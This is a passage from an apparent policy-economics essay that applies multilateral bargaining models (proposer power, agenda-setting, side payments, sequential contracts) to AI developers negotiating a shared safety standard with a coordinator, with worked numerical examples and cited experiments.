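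Ali and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a proposal needs q votes, fewer than the number of parties, and in every round the parties can rule out at least q of themselves as the next proposer. The first proposer then takes the whole gain in every stationary equilibrium, however patient or risk-averse the parties are. Under majority rule, three developers must know exactly who proposes next to meet this condition, but eleven need only rule out six. The proposer then needs five votes besides its own, and at least five other developers cannot propose next, even if the proposer is one of the six.

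To see why this works without a deadline, take three developers with δ = 0.9 and suppose that A must offer at least 0.1 of the gain to win a vote. B proposes next, so C will reject anything below 0.1 now only if it expects at least 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, from B. But B also makes its offer to whichever developer will accept less, so A and C must both require at least 0.111 in that round. Whichever of them will not propose in the following round must then expect to receive at least 0.123 in it, and so on. Twenty-two rounds after A's proposal, a proposer would have to offer more than the whole gain to win a single vote. That is impossible, and the same argument rules out any other positive amount, so A can win a vote by offering nothing.

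A coordinator could create this situation without changing anyone's chance of proposing. If the organizers of a three-party lottery draw each proposer one round early and announce the result, the first proposer's share at δ = 0.9 rises from 0.70 to 1. If they announce only one party that will *not* propose next, the first proposer keeps 0.81 on average, according to the formula that Ali and colleagues derive. In very large groups under majority rule, the proposer's share rises from 0.55 with no notice to 0.65 when the parties can rule out a quarter of the group as the next proposer, 0.79 when they can rule out 40%, and 1 when they can rule out half. In this model, publishing an agenda concentrates power, even if it is meant only to be transparent.

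Unanimity removes the effect because the proposer also needs the vote of whoever proposes next, who requires the largest share to agree. With three developers in a fixed rotation and δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps 0.37 of the total under unanimity and all of it under majority rule.

Even under unanimity, though, the proposer can take everything if a party that refuses an offer loses its turn to propose. Ali and colleagues credit this result to Debraj Ray. A developer that refuses knows it will again be a responder in the next round. Its share x must therefore equal δx, so it is zero, just as with a permanent proposer. A chair who always passes over the last objector when inviting the next draft would give the current drafter this power.

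The first proposer's advantage also depends on the next proposer being unable to make binding promises. Suppose B could bind itself to propose an equal split. C would then expect a third of the gain next round, worth 0.3 today at δ = 0.9, and A would have to offer C that much. A developer due to write the second draft could therefore weaken the first drafter's bargaining position by publishing fair terms early, if the others believed it would keep to them.

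Ali and colleagues show that when the parties can rule out enough future proposers and the talks have a last round, the first proposer gets everything in every subgame-perfect equilibrium (every equilibrium without empty threats). The objection that majority bargaining has many equilibria even with a deadline is therefore weaker in this case. The result depends on assuming stationarity only if the talks could go on forever.

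### An experiment on predictability

Agranov and colleagues tested this theory with students at the University of California, Irvine, and the California Institute of Technology. Groups of three divided a fixed number of points by majority vote, in one, two or three rounds. In each session, students played the same game 15 or 20 times, with the groups reshuffled each time.

In the three-round games, everyone got zero if no proposal passed. Before each vote, the students learned who would propose next, one person who would not, or nothing. The shorter games were meant to spare them part of the reasoning. In the one-round game, for example, if the proposal failed, the proposer got 5%, one responder got 5% and the other got 90%, roughly what each would expect after correctly working out two later rounds.

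The table gives the first proposer's average share of the points in accepted first-round offers. It covers only the second half of each session, when the students had some experience.

| Game | Predicted | UC Irvine | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 95% | 61% | 70% |
| Two rounds, next proposer known | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Three rounds, next proposer known | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| Three rounds, one responder ruled out as next proposer | 92% | 44% | not run |
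| Three rounds, first proposer ruled out as next proposer | 54% | 43% | not run |
| Three rounds, no notice | 67% | 41% | not run |

First proposers got more than an equal share of 33%. In the three-round games at UC Irvine, they got between 41% and 44% whatever the students knew about the next proposer, while the predictions for those games range from 54% to 100%.

The students apparently struggled to see which partner should accept a smaller share. When the first proposer knew that someone else would propose next, 46% of the UC Irvine offers that relied on a single partner went to the next proposer, who should have held out for more. The figure at Caltech was 25%. The UC Irvine responders did not recognize their own positions either, since those in a weak position were no more likely to accept a given offer than those in a strong one.

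Many students fell back on equal splits, either among all three or between the proposer and one partner. At UC Irvine, these made up 14% of offers in the one-round game and 83% in the three-round game with a known, different next proposer. The inequality of an offer affected votes in the three-round games, where people could not easily tell what they would get if they refused, but had no detectable effect in the one-round games. A general dislike of inequality therefore does not explain the equal splits well.

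Cautious offers also made sense given how the others voted, because even a proposer who understood the theory could not have profited from it when the responders did not understand it. Agranov and colleagues estimate that the most profitable three-round offer at UC Irvine would have kept only 51% for the proposer, and that the average offer earned about 90% of what that offer would have earned.

An early draft of the study also covered games with no fixed last round. In those games, Agranov and colleagues found that announcing the next proposer did lead first proposers to choose weaker partners, but raised the first proposers' own shares only slightly.

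AI developers can hire people to work through the backward induction, and the Caltech students, who had stronger mathematical backgrounds, did get more as proposers. But they still got only half the predicted share in the three-round game. A coordinator would also need the other developers to recognize how weak their positions were, and to believe that the rest had recognized it too. A published drafting schedule therefore seems unlikely to give the first drafter close to the whole gain.

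### One chance to propose

A coordinator may be allowed to submit only one draft. Kim (2017), in *One Bite at the Apple*, analyses a version of the lottery in which a party whose proposal fails cannot propose again. The talks end after n rounds, when everyone has had a turn.

If the first proposal fails, the proposer has nothing left to bargain with, and the others can expect to divide the whole gain among themselves. Each of the n − 1 others expects 1/(n − 1) next round, which is worth δ/(n − 1) today. Under majority rule, the first proposer has to buy half of their votes, at a total cost of δ/2. Under unanimity it has to buy all of them, at a total cost of δ. It therefore keeps

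- 1 − δ/2 under majority rule, and
- 1 − δ under unanimity.

Neither share depends on n. At δ = 0.9 they are 0.55 and 0.10, the limits that the ordinary lottery also approaches in very large groups. In a large group, a failed proposer would have almost no chance of winning the lottery again, so losing that chance makes little difference.

The first proposer can be at a large disadvantage in a small group. Under unanimity, it gets less than each of the others whenever δ is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 with three parties, 0.80 with five and 0.91 with eleven. At δ = 0.9 and three developers, the first proposer gets 0.10 and the other two get 0.45 each. With eleven, it gets 0.10 and the others get 0.09 each. Adding developers therefore leaves the coordinator's share unchanged but turns its disadvantage into a small advantage. Faster rounds raise δ, which only shrinks the proposer's advantage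 in the ordinary lottery, but here the proposer's share approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

Kim also tested the model on students at UC Irvine, in groups of three and seven, with a total that shrank by 20% after each failed proposal. For groups of three under unanimity, the model predicted that the first proposer would keep 20% and give the others 40% each. Only 48 of 882 proposals gave the proposer less than an equal share, and on average proposers kept slightly more than a third. This is hard to attribute to generosity, since a proposer who wanted a fairer split than the predicted one would have kept between 20% and 33%.

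In groups of three under majority rule, a failed proposer's vote should take the smallest share to win in the second round. Yet in 30 of the 36 second-round proposals that left someone with almost nothing, that person was the failed proposer. Some of this was revenge, since only 46% of the proposals that relied on a single partner left out the person who could not propose when a computer had picked that person at random. A coordinator whose only draft fails may therefore face resentment as well as lose its turn. But Kim's results suggest that a coordinator whose first draft succeeds is unlikely to end up with less than an equal share.

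### Competing for the right to propose

Developers may also compete for the role, as in the models of Fu and Li, by lobbying, hiring experts to prepare drafts or courting whoever chairs the talks. Yildirim (2007), in *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, adds such a contest to Baron and Ferejohn's model and works out how much of the gain it uses up. Before each round, every party decides how much to spend to raise its chance of being the proposer. This spending produces nothing of value to the group.

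In the simplest version, a party's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Call the total T. Identical parties can then each expect (1 − T)/n from the whole process. Under unanimity, the winner keeps what is left after paying the others, and it gives up the δ(1 − T)/n that it would have received as a responder. The prize for winning is the difference:

1 − δ(1 − T).

In a contest of this kind, n identical parties together spend a fraction (n − 1)/n of the prize. Setting T equal to that amount and solving gives

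T = (n − 1)(1 − δ) / [1 + (n − 1)(1 − δ)].

Under majority rule, the prize is larger, at 1 − δ(1 − T)/2, because the winner pays for fewer votes and a loser may get nothing. These are the fractions of the total gain that the parties spend at δ = 0.9:

| Parties | Unanimity | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Competing for the proposer role uses up two-thirds of the prize with three parties and ten-elevenths with eleven. The winner still gets a good deal once the contest is over, but beforehand each party can expect to gain little from competing. With eleven developers under majority rule, each can expect only 0.014 of the gain, compared with 0.091 if a lottery chose the proposer without a contest.

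Yildirim shows that identical parties waste the least effort competing to propose when agreement must be unanimous, but this result depends on the parties competing again in each round. *On the (In-)Efficiency of Unanimity in Multilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Recognition* (Quérou and Soubeyran, 2010) instead models a single contest at the start, which fixes each party's chance of proposing for the rest of the talks. A majority rule can then waste less effort than unanimity if the parties differ slightly in patience.

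The waste is greatest when the highest spender is certain to become the proposer. *Recognition for sale* (Ali, 2015) models each round as an *all-pay auction*, in which every party pays its bid and the highest bidder proposes. At most one party can expect to profit from the auction, so the others expect nothing from future rounds and will accept almost nothing in exchange for their votes now. If no party has a veto, the first proposer takes the whole gain. When the parties are identical, their bids add up to the whole gain on average, so the competition uses up all the benefit of agreement.

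Under unanimity, identical bidders get the same result, but differences in the cost of bidding matter more. If one developer can lobby more cheaply than the rest, it is the only party that expects to gain from future rounds, so any other proposer has to offer it enough to win its consent. Ali finds that, as the time between offers approaches zero, this developer gets almost the whole gain even if another party makes the proposal. A company with a large policy staff could therefore benefit from an open competition for the drafting role without winning it.

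Developers could avoid these problems by drawing lots for the role of proposer. Under majority rule, they would do better to hold each draw only when the next draft is due, because announcing the next proposer early would, at least in theory, strengthen the current one.

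## Bargaining over how strict the standard is

A common standard holds every developer to the same level of strictness, so the coordinator cannot loosen it for one without loosening it for all. If one developer will accept at most a one-week review before release, the coordinator has to offer a one-week review to all of them, including those that would have agreed to a month. When parties divide a sum, by contrast, a proposer can give one of them more without giving more to the rest.

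### One offer against a fallback

The standard model of this problem is the *agenda-setter model* from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). The coordinator in this model is a local official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and has the sole right to propose one. Voters accept or reject the proposal in a referendum. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the official cannot change, such as last year's budget or no budget. Each voter has an ideal budget and votes for any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback. The official knows the voters' preferences, and so proposes the largest budget that will pass.

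The outcome depends heavily on what happens if the proposal is rejected. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can ask voters to pay to replace it. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that all of them consider too expensive.

Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a way to test the model. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain amount without a vote, and this amount grew by 6% a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916. A district with a low base had a worse fallback, so the model predicts that it would spend more than a similar district with a high base. If competing proposals kept officials in check, the base would make no difference. They were still developing this test in 1978.

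### The most reluctant developer sets the limit

Suppose strictness runs from 0 (today's practice) to 1, and the fallback is 0. The coordinator wants 1, makes the only proposal and has no vote. The n developers have evenly spaced ideal points, i/(n + 1) for developer i. With three developers, the ideal points are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each developer dislikes a standard that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount, so it accepts anything up to twice its ideal point. For example, a developer with an ideal point of 0.25 is indifferent between 0 and 0.5.

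Under unanimity, the coordinator needs the consent of the developer with the lowest ideal, so the strictest standard that passes is

2/(n + 1).

If k votes are enough, the coordinator can ignore the n − k most reluctant developers. The limit is then 2(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

| Developers | Unanimity | All but one | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
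| 9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |

If a standard of 1 meant the 30-day review that Hassabis proposes, a coordinator that needs unanimity would get a 15-day review with three developers and a 6-day review with nine. Under majority rule, it would get the full 30 days with any odd number of developers, because the middle developer's ideal is always 0.5 and the strictest standard it would accept is 1.

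How much the coordinator gains from its right to propose depends on the voting rule. Under unanimity, the most reluctant developer would choose a standard of 1/(n + 1) if it made the proposal. The coordinator gets twice that, but the difference shrinks from 0.25 with three developers to 0.10 with nine. Under majority rule, free competition between drafts would lead to the middle developer's ideal of 0.5, so the coordinator's sole right to propose raises the standard by 0.5 however many developers there are.

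Political scientists call the unanimity result the "law of the least ambitious program". This is Arild Underdal's claim that agreements needing everyone's consent can go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) discusses the claim and cites a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus was the rule in practice in 79% of cases. *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2002) reaches a similar result for companies. When a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

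Adding developers weakens the standard only if the new ones are more reluctant than all those already negotiating. A tenth developer with an ideal of 0.6 would not change the standard under unanimity. The even spacing is still a reasonable guide to the average outcome, because the lowest of n ideals would average 1/(n + 1) if each were an independent random draw between 0 and 1.

The majority result seems less likely to hold if the standard is voluntary. With nine developers, a standard of 1 leaves four of them worse off than no standard, so they may refuse to join.

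A coordinator that only convenes can also affect strictness through the order of votes. Suppose three developers vote in turn on two drafts, at 0.2 and 0.4, and each draft needs unanimous approval. If the stricter draft comes first, the developer with an ideal of 0.25 vetoes it, knowing that the others will then accept 0.2. If the laxer draft comes first, the developers who want a stricter standard veto it, knowing that 0.4 will then pass. Hovi and Sprinz use a two-party version of this example to show that the most ambitious proposal can win even when everyone has a veto. The convener therefore benefits from scheduling the draft it likes least first, as long as nobody can add a third vote.

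### Changing the fallback

An incident can make having no standard worse for every developer, for instance because customers stop trusting companies that have signed nothing. If a developer's loss is proportional to the distance between the standard and the developer's ideal, and the incident adds 0.2 to that loss when there is no deal, each developer will accept 0.2 more strictness than before. The limit under unanimity then rises from 0.5 to 0.7 with three developers, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with nine.

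To get a standard of 1 from nine developers, the coordinator would need an incident that adds 0.8. It would then have complete power, but even the developer that wants the strictest standard, with an ideal of 0.9, would think the result too strict, as with the overpriced bridge. The coordinator also benefits from a bad fallback without having to address the harm that caused it, which is an uncomfortable incentive for a body concerned with safety.

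A modest standard already in force instead lowers the strictest standard that developers will accept. If the fallback is 0.1, three developers will agree to at most 0.4 rather than 0.5. Nine developers will agree to nothing stricter than 0.1, because that is already the most reluctant developer's ideal. A coordinator that wants strict rules may therefore regret an interim agreement.

It could avoid this problem with an expiry clause that returns everyone to 0 unless they renew the standard. Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget afresh, might strengthen the agencies in the same way. But a standard that expires loses the protection that a unanimity requirement gives to existing rules. Hovi and Sprinz point out that once a rule is in place, its strongest supporter can veto any attempt to weaken it. Any permanent member of the UN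 Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but after they passed, any permanent member could keep them in place.

The fallback may also be a strict pending law. Suppose the law would impose a strictness of 1, but legislators will drop it if the developers agree on another standard. A coordinator that wants leniency can exploit this fallback. Under majority rule it gets 0, because the middle developer is indifferent between 0 and 1. Under unanimity, the developer that wants the strictest standard sets the limit, so the coordinator can bring strictness down to 0.5 with three developers but only to 0.8 with nine. A milder law can lead to a stricter agreement. With three developers, that developer would accept 0.5 to avoid a law at 1, but nothing below 0.7 to avoid a law at 0.8.

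Usually nobody knows whether the law will pass. Let p be the chance of a law at 1, with 0 as the outcome otherwise. If losses are again proportional to distance, all n developers accept any standard between

p(n − 1)/(n + 1) and p + 2(1 − p)/(n + 1).

With nine developers, this range runs from 0 to 0.2 when there is no threat of a law, from 0.2 to 0.4 when p is one in four, and from 0.8 to 1 when the law is certain. A coordinator that wants a strict standard proposes the top of the range, and one that wants a lenient standard proposes the bottom. Raising p moves the range up but leaves its width at 2/(n + 1), so a more likely law makes the standard stricter without giving the coordinator more choice over it.

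Economists have studied such threats mainly in environmental policy. In an early example, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), the prospect of legislation induces polluters to sign voluntary agreements. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of legislation depends on a lobbying contest between green and polluter groups. A voluntary agreement that improves welfare still emerges, and it is more efficient than the threatened pollution quota. Lobbying would still matter to the coordinator, because in the nine-developer example, cutting p from 25% to 15% lowers the strictest possible agreement from 0.40 to 0.32.

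### Side payments

Payments let the coordinator compensate reluctant developers without relaxing the standard for everyone. With three developers and proportional losses, moving from no standard to a standard of 1 makes the most reluctant developer worse off by 0.5, leaves the middle one no better or worse off, and makes the most eager one better off by 0.5. If the coordinator can propose that the most eager developer pay 0.5 to the most reluctant, all three are willing to accept the standard of 1.

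The same method works with any number of developers, so side payments can restore the coordinator's full power even under unanimity. For odd n, the payments total (n − 1)/4, which is 0.5 with three developers and 2 with nine. The developers are also left with no gain over the fallback. At a standard of 0.5, the three developers would jointly gain 1 over the fallback, but at a standard of 1 their gains and losses cancel out. A coordinator that cannot make the keen developers pay would have to fund the payments itself.

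A bigger problem is that compensation rewards reluctance. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, compares agreements with and without side payments when each country chooses its own negotiator. Without payments, a project must benefit every country to go ahead. If each country has an independent 90% chance of benefiting, three countries all agree 73% of the time, and nine only 39%. With payments, a project can go ahead whenever its total value is positive. But a country then gains by appointing a negotiator who values the project less than it does, because that negotiator will get more compensation.

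Each country ignores most of the harm that appointing a reluctant negotiator does to the others, so the negotiators become more reluctant as the group grows. Harstad's formulas imply that in a group of n countries, the chance of agreement falls to 1/n of what it would be with sincere negotiators. In a group of nine, a project that sincere negotiators would approve 90% of the time would pass only 10% of the time. Payments still help when the parties value the project very differently and there is little uncertainty about its cost. An AI developer could use the same tactic by sending its most sceptical lawyer, or by having its board approve only a narrow mandate.

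Majority rule creates the opposite incentive. The party that assembles the coalition wants members that need little compensation, so each country has some reason to appoint a negotiator who is keen to agree, to avoid being left out.

Payments can go to a holdout's allies instead of the holdout itself. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants under a unanimity rule in the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated the UK's former allies, and the isolated UK government eventually made concessions.

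### Trading several issues together

A package of issues can compensate a developer in place of a payment. A developer that loses 0.5 from strict testing might accept it if the package also includes a concession on audit access worth 0.5 to that developer. This restores some of the coordinator's power under unanimity, but the coordinator must accept weaker rules elsewhere to get stricter tests.

Packages also take time to negotiate. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), pairs of people bargained over three items, only some of which were worth trading. Some pairs knew the total gain available but not which items produced it. They did nearly as well as fully informed pairs when they could make offers on bundles, and about as badly as pairs with no information when they had to bargain item by item. But people made more aggressive offers on bundles than on single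 items, and took longest to compromise on them. The experiment had only two parties and no coordinator, so it supports bundling as a way to find good deals but does not show that bundling gives a coordinator proposal power.

If no party has a veto, bundling can be much more powerful. In Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, a coordinator makes every proposal for a fixed number of rounds, and whatever passes becomes the fallback for the next round. One of their examples has three voters and four packages, W, X, Y and Z. The coordinator likes W best and Z least, and Z is the initial fallback. The voters rank the packages as follows:

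- voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

All three voters prefer Z to W, yet the coordinator gets W in three rounds by proposing Y, then X, then W. Voters 1 and 3 vote yes in the last round because they prefer W to X. They also vote yes in the first two rounds, because everyone can see that a yes vote leads to W and a no vote leads to X. Neither trusts the group to stay at Z, because a majority prefers Y to Z and the coordinator can always propose Y later.

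This works because majority preferences can cycle, which cannot happen when voters with single-peaked preferences choose a single level of strictness. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that with three or more separate issues, the coordinator can almost always find the improvements it needs, and that adding transfers guarantees them. With transfers and majority rule, the coordinator can get its favourite outcome from any starting point within three rounds. The coordinator would therefore gain from combining test thresholds, audit access and funding in one negotiation, even if the developers had already settled one of them.

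The result needs a deadline and a rule without vetoes. Under unanimity, any of the three voters could insist on Z.

### Tiers of obligation

The coordinator could also offer tiers instead of a single level. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer that needs one other party's consent but does not know that party's ideal level. They find that the proposer often does best to offer a menu running from some minimum level up to its own ideal. If higher ideal levels are less likely than lower ones, the best menu extends down to the fallback, the level that applies after a veto. The other party then often gets exactly what it wants, so the proposer avoids a veto by giving up most of its power.

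With many developers, tiers can achieve higher average strictness than a single standard. If each developer picked its own ideal, average strictness would be 0.5 regardless of the number of developers, while a single standard under unanimity falls to 0.2 with nine. If the coordinator offered only the top tier, five of the nine would take it, for an average of 0.56, but the other four would stay at 0. Offering only the top tier would therefore be a poor choice if the most careless developer determines the risk.

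These averages are probably too optimistic, because the ideal points describe the level each developer wants for *everyone*. A developer that would like all nine at 0.9 may not choose 0.9 for itself while a rival operates at 0.1. Assigning tiers by capability would avoid this, but the developers would then bargain over the assignment. Harstad notes that varying the parties' obligations works much like side payments, and so gives them the same reason to send reluctant negotiators.

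### Whose refusal is real?

So far the coordinator has known every developer's ideal point, but developers should want to hide them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that a proposer who knows the other party's ideal point will propose twice that amount, leaving the other party no better off than under the fallback. If the coordinator believed whatever developers claimed, the most reluctant developer would do best to claim half its true ideal. The coordinator would then double the claim and propose the developer's true ideal, 1/(n + 1), losing its whole advantage from proposing.

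A sensible coordinator would not take such claims at face value, but it may still have to give in to them. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) models a proposer who keeps making offers to one veto player. Suppose that a developer's ideal standard is either 0.4 or 0.6, and that delay does almost no harm. The coordinator could ask for 1 and come down to 0.8 if the developer refuses, since even a developer with an ideal of 0.4 accepts 0.8. But a developer with an ideal of 0.6 prefers 0.8 to 1, so it also refuses the first offer and waits. The coordinator therefore gets about 0.8 from either type.

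The coordinator can do better by starting with a lax offer of about 0.2. The reluctant type of developer accepts, because refusing would convince the coordinator that it was dealing with the keener type. The keener type does refuse, and the coordinator can then insist on 1, since it no longer has any reason to lower its demand. The average standard is above 0.8 if there is more than a 75% chance that the developer is the keener type. The drawback is that the standard is only 0.2 if the developer really is reluctant. There are also other equilibria in which the coordinator keeps backing down, so the outcome depends heavily on what the parties expect of each other.

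Developers may also show their reluctance by stalling. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, finds that when two regions have private information, side payments and differentiated policies fit local conditions better but create conflict and therefore delay, so it can be efficient to rule out side payments. In *Brook No Compromise*, even parties willing to compromise may wait, because neither knows whether the other really prefers the status quo and each wants to find out more before giving way. A long delay by a developer is therefore weak evidence that it will never sign.

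Public threats raise the same difficulty. Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* describes how Turkey publicly took a hard line before NATO's vote on admitting Finland and Sweden. The two applicants agreed to lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies, and the United States authorised a sale of fighter jets. Such threats resemble the unreliable commitments modelled in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024). Under unanimity, each party is tempted to demand too much in the hope that the others' commitments fail, and the resulting delay worsens as the group grows.

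Requiring all but one of the parties to agree removes the delay entirely in that model, because a proposer can leave out whichever party demands the most. Miettinen and Vanberg's parties are dividing a sum, and a proposer has less scope to win votes one at a time when the parties are setting a single level of strictness. But the rule still helps the coordinator in that case. With nine developers, it raises the strictest standard that can pass from 0.2 to 0.4, and a lone developer that exaggerates its reluctance can no longer push the standard below 0.2.

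## Negotiating with one developer at a time

A coordinator can also sign up developers one by one instead of putting a single proposal to the group, and competition law may require this. In 2020 the European Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts with each manufacturer separately. Joint talks would have been illegal because the manufacturers were competitors, according to *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026).

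If the coordinator needs every developer's signature, it can easily end up with less than an equal share when it negotiates with them separately. This can happen even though separate talks seem to favour the coordinator, as the only party that takes part in all of them.

### Three signatures and a gain of 8

Suppose a standard is worth 8 to the coordinator if developers A, B and C all sign, and nothing otherwise. The coordinator gives each developer money or something else of value, such as access to computing power, in return for signing. It meets A, then B, then C, once each, and any refusal ends the project. In each meeting, a coin toss decides which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so on average each side gets half of their joint gain from agreeing.

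If payments are final as soon as the coordinator makes them, backward induction gives the following result:

- When the coordinator meets C, it has already paid A and B and cannot get that money back. The whole 8 now depends on C, so C gets 4 and the coordinator expects to keep 4.
- When the coordinator meets B, it expects only 4 from going on, so B gets 2.
- When the coordinator meets A, it expects only 2 from going on, so A gets 1.

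The coordinator receives 8, pays out 7 and keeps 1, although an equal four-way split would have given it 2. C gets four times as much as A for the same signature because it signs last. If C refused, the coordinator would lose the 3 it had already paid A and B.

A *contingent contract* removes this risk. It takes effect only if the other developers also sign, so the coordinator owes nothing until it has all three signatures. A now bargains over the whole 8 and gets 4 on average. B gets 2, half of what remains, and C gets 1, half of what is left after that. This reverses the order of the developers' gains, but the coordinator still keeps only 1.

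| | A (signs first) | B | C (signs last) | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final payments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Contingent contracts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal four-way split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under contingent contracts, the coordinator has little reason to resist A's demands, because most of the money would otherwise go to B and C. Each extra 1 it promises A costs B 0.5, C 0.25 and the coordinator only 0.25.

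This result depends on how each pair bargains. Suppose instead of tossing a coin, the coordinator and each developer agree on a payment that gives both the same gain, after allowing for the coordinator's later payments. Final payments still leave the developers with 1, 2 and 4 and the coordinator with 1, but contingent contracts now give all four parties 2. Contingent contracts protect the coordinator from losing its early payments under either bargaining method, but they do not always increase its share.

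Holding the three negotiations at the same time makes the type of contract more important. Assume each pair again aims for equal gains and expects the other two developers to sign. With contingent contracts, everyone gets 2. With final payments, each developer bargains as if the whole 8 depended on it alone and expects 4. The coordinator would owe 12 for a standard worth 8, so it would not start.

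With n developers and coin tosses, the coordinator's share is

1/2ⁿ

under either type of contract. That is 12.5% with three developers, 3.1% with five and 0.05% with eleven, compared with equal shares of 25%, 16.7% and 8.3%. The ratio of the coordinator's share to an equal share falls from 0.5 to 0.19 and then to 0.006, whereas the proposer's ratio rises with group size when everyone votes on one proposal. Each additional developer halves the coordinator's share, so the coordinator benefits from adding one only if this more than doubles the total gain.

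A coordinator with more bargaining power gets a larger share. If there are n developers and the coordinator makes the offer with probability φ in each meeting, its share is φⁿ. To get even an equal share, it must make the offer 63% of the time with three developers, 70% with five and 80% with eleven. If it always makes the offer, it gets everything, as the permanent proposer does in a group vote.

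### Why developers wait

Real developers could refuse an offer and meet the coordinator again later. If payments are final, this gives each of them a reason to wait. Suppose B and C have yet to sign. The coordinator expects 4 from its last negotiation, so it would lose by offering more than 4 for the next signature. But if B refuses and C signs next, B becomes the last signer and gets 4. Unless B and C lose something by waiting, the coordinator must give up its whole gain to get either of them to sign first.

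*Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2018) models a similar situation, in which the coordinator meets a randomly chosen developer in each round and needs a given number of signatures. The developers cannot all refuse forever, because then none would be the last signer and refusing would gain them nothing. In equilibrium, meetings fail just often enough for the loss from delay to cancel out the benefit of waiting. Only the early signatures are delayed, and the expected delay increases with the number of signatures needed.

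The delay arises only if developers have enough bargaining power in each meeting. If the coordinator also values the standard highly, giving developers more of this power makes them worse off, because they lose more from the longer delay than they gain from better terms. As the standard's value to the coordinator grows without limit, the expected time to completion also grows without limit, and the developers' payoffs approach zero. Developers may therefore prefer a coordinator that makes most of the offers, even though each would like a strong position in its own meeting.

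An older paper, *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (Cai 2000), models a central party that bargains with the others one at a time and pays them in cash. If the parties are patient, agreement can take a long time, and the delay can grow quickly with the number of parties. With many parties, they may never agree. Nobody has private information, so the delay does not come from parties trying to find out how reluctant the others are. However, Iaryczower and Oliveros point out that the model also has equilibria without delay, so it shows that separate talks can stall but not that they usually will.

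In Cai's model, the central party meets the others in a fixed order. In *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (2009), the central party can move back and forth between the others, but some equilibria still involve wasteful delay. The longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players. With one coordinator, going from three developers to eleven would make that delay about nine times as long.

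### Signatures the coordinator can do without

A coordinator is in a much stronger position if it can replace a developer that refuses. Ilya Segal (1999) and Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray (2006) study a principal that makes all the offers to a group of agents whose deals affect one another. Iaryczower and Oliveros explain that a principal that can offer different terms to different agents may profit from their failure to coordinate. Genicot and Ray's principal does this by combining simultaneous and sequential offers, and Münster and Reisinger report that the principal captures most of the gain.

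Suppose again that the standard is worth 8 to the coordinator, which now makes every offer. Complying costs each signer 1. A developer that stays outside loses 2 once the standard takes effect, perhaps because customers prefer certified models. If the standard needs all three signatures, any developer can block it by refusing to sign, and loses nothing. The coordinator must then pay each developer 1 to cover its costs, and keeps 5.

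Now suppose that two signatures are enough. If A refuses, the coordinator can still pay B and C 1 each to sign, and A loses 2. A would therefore pay the coordinator up to 1 to be included. So would B, because C could take its place. Once A and B have signed, C will also pay up to 1 to avoid being left out. The coordinator ends up with 11, and each developer loses 2, though none would have lost anything if all three had refused.

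This approach works only because the agreement leaves outsiders worse off. If outsiders instead benefited from the others' restraint, each developer might hope to be the one left out, and the coordinator could not pressure it by threatening to go ahead without it.

Having more developers than it needs does not guarantee the coordinator a quick agreement either. In Iaryczower and Oliveros' model, the coordinator needs only some of the developers, yet delay still arises whether outsiders gain, lose or are unaffected. To rule out playing developers off against each other, the model assumes that developers in the same position get the same terms.

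For AI standards, the coordinator's power would depend on which developer refuses. The coordinator could probably go ahead without a small company. It would have more trouble replacing one of the few leading developers if the others would slow down only when that company did too.

### Whom to approach first

In the example with a gain of 8, the order of the meetings affects what each developer gets but not what the coordinator gets, even if some developers are tougher bargainers than others. The coordinator's share is the product of its chances of making the offer in each meeting. If these are 80%, 50% and 20%, it gets 8% of the gain in any order. Münster and Reisinger describe a related result by Krasteva and Yildirim, in which a buyer negotiates with two sellers of complementary products. There, the order matters only if the value of a single deal is uncertain.

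The order of negotiations matters when each deal has some value of its own and affects the other developer. Münster and Reisinger study a principal that negotiates with two agents who differ only in bargaining power, measured by the probability of making the offer.

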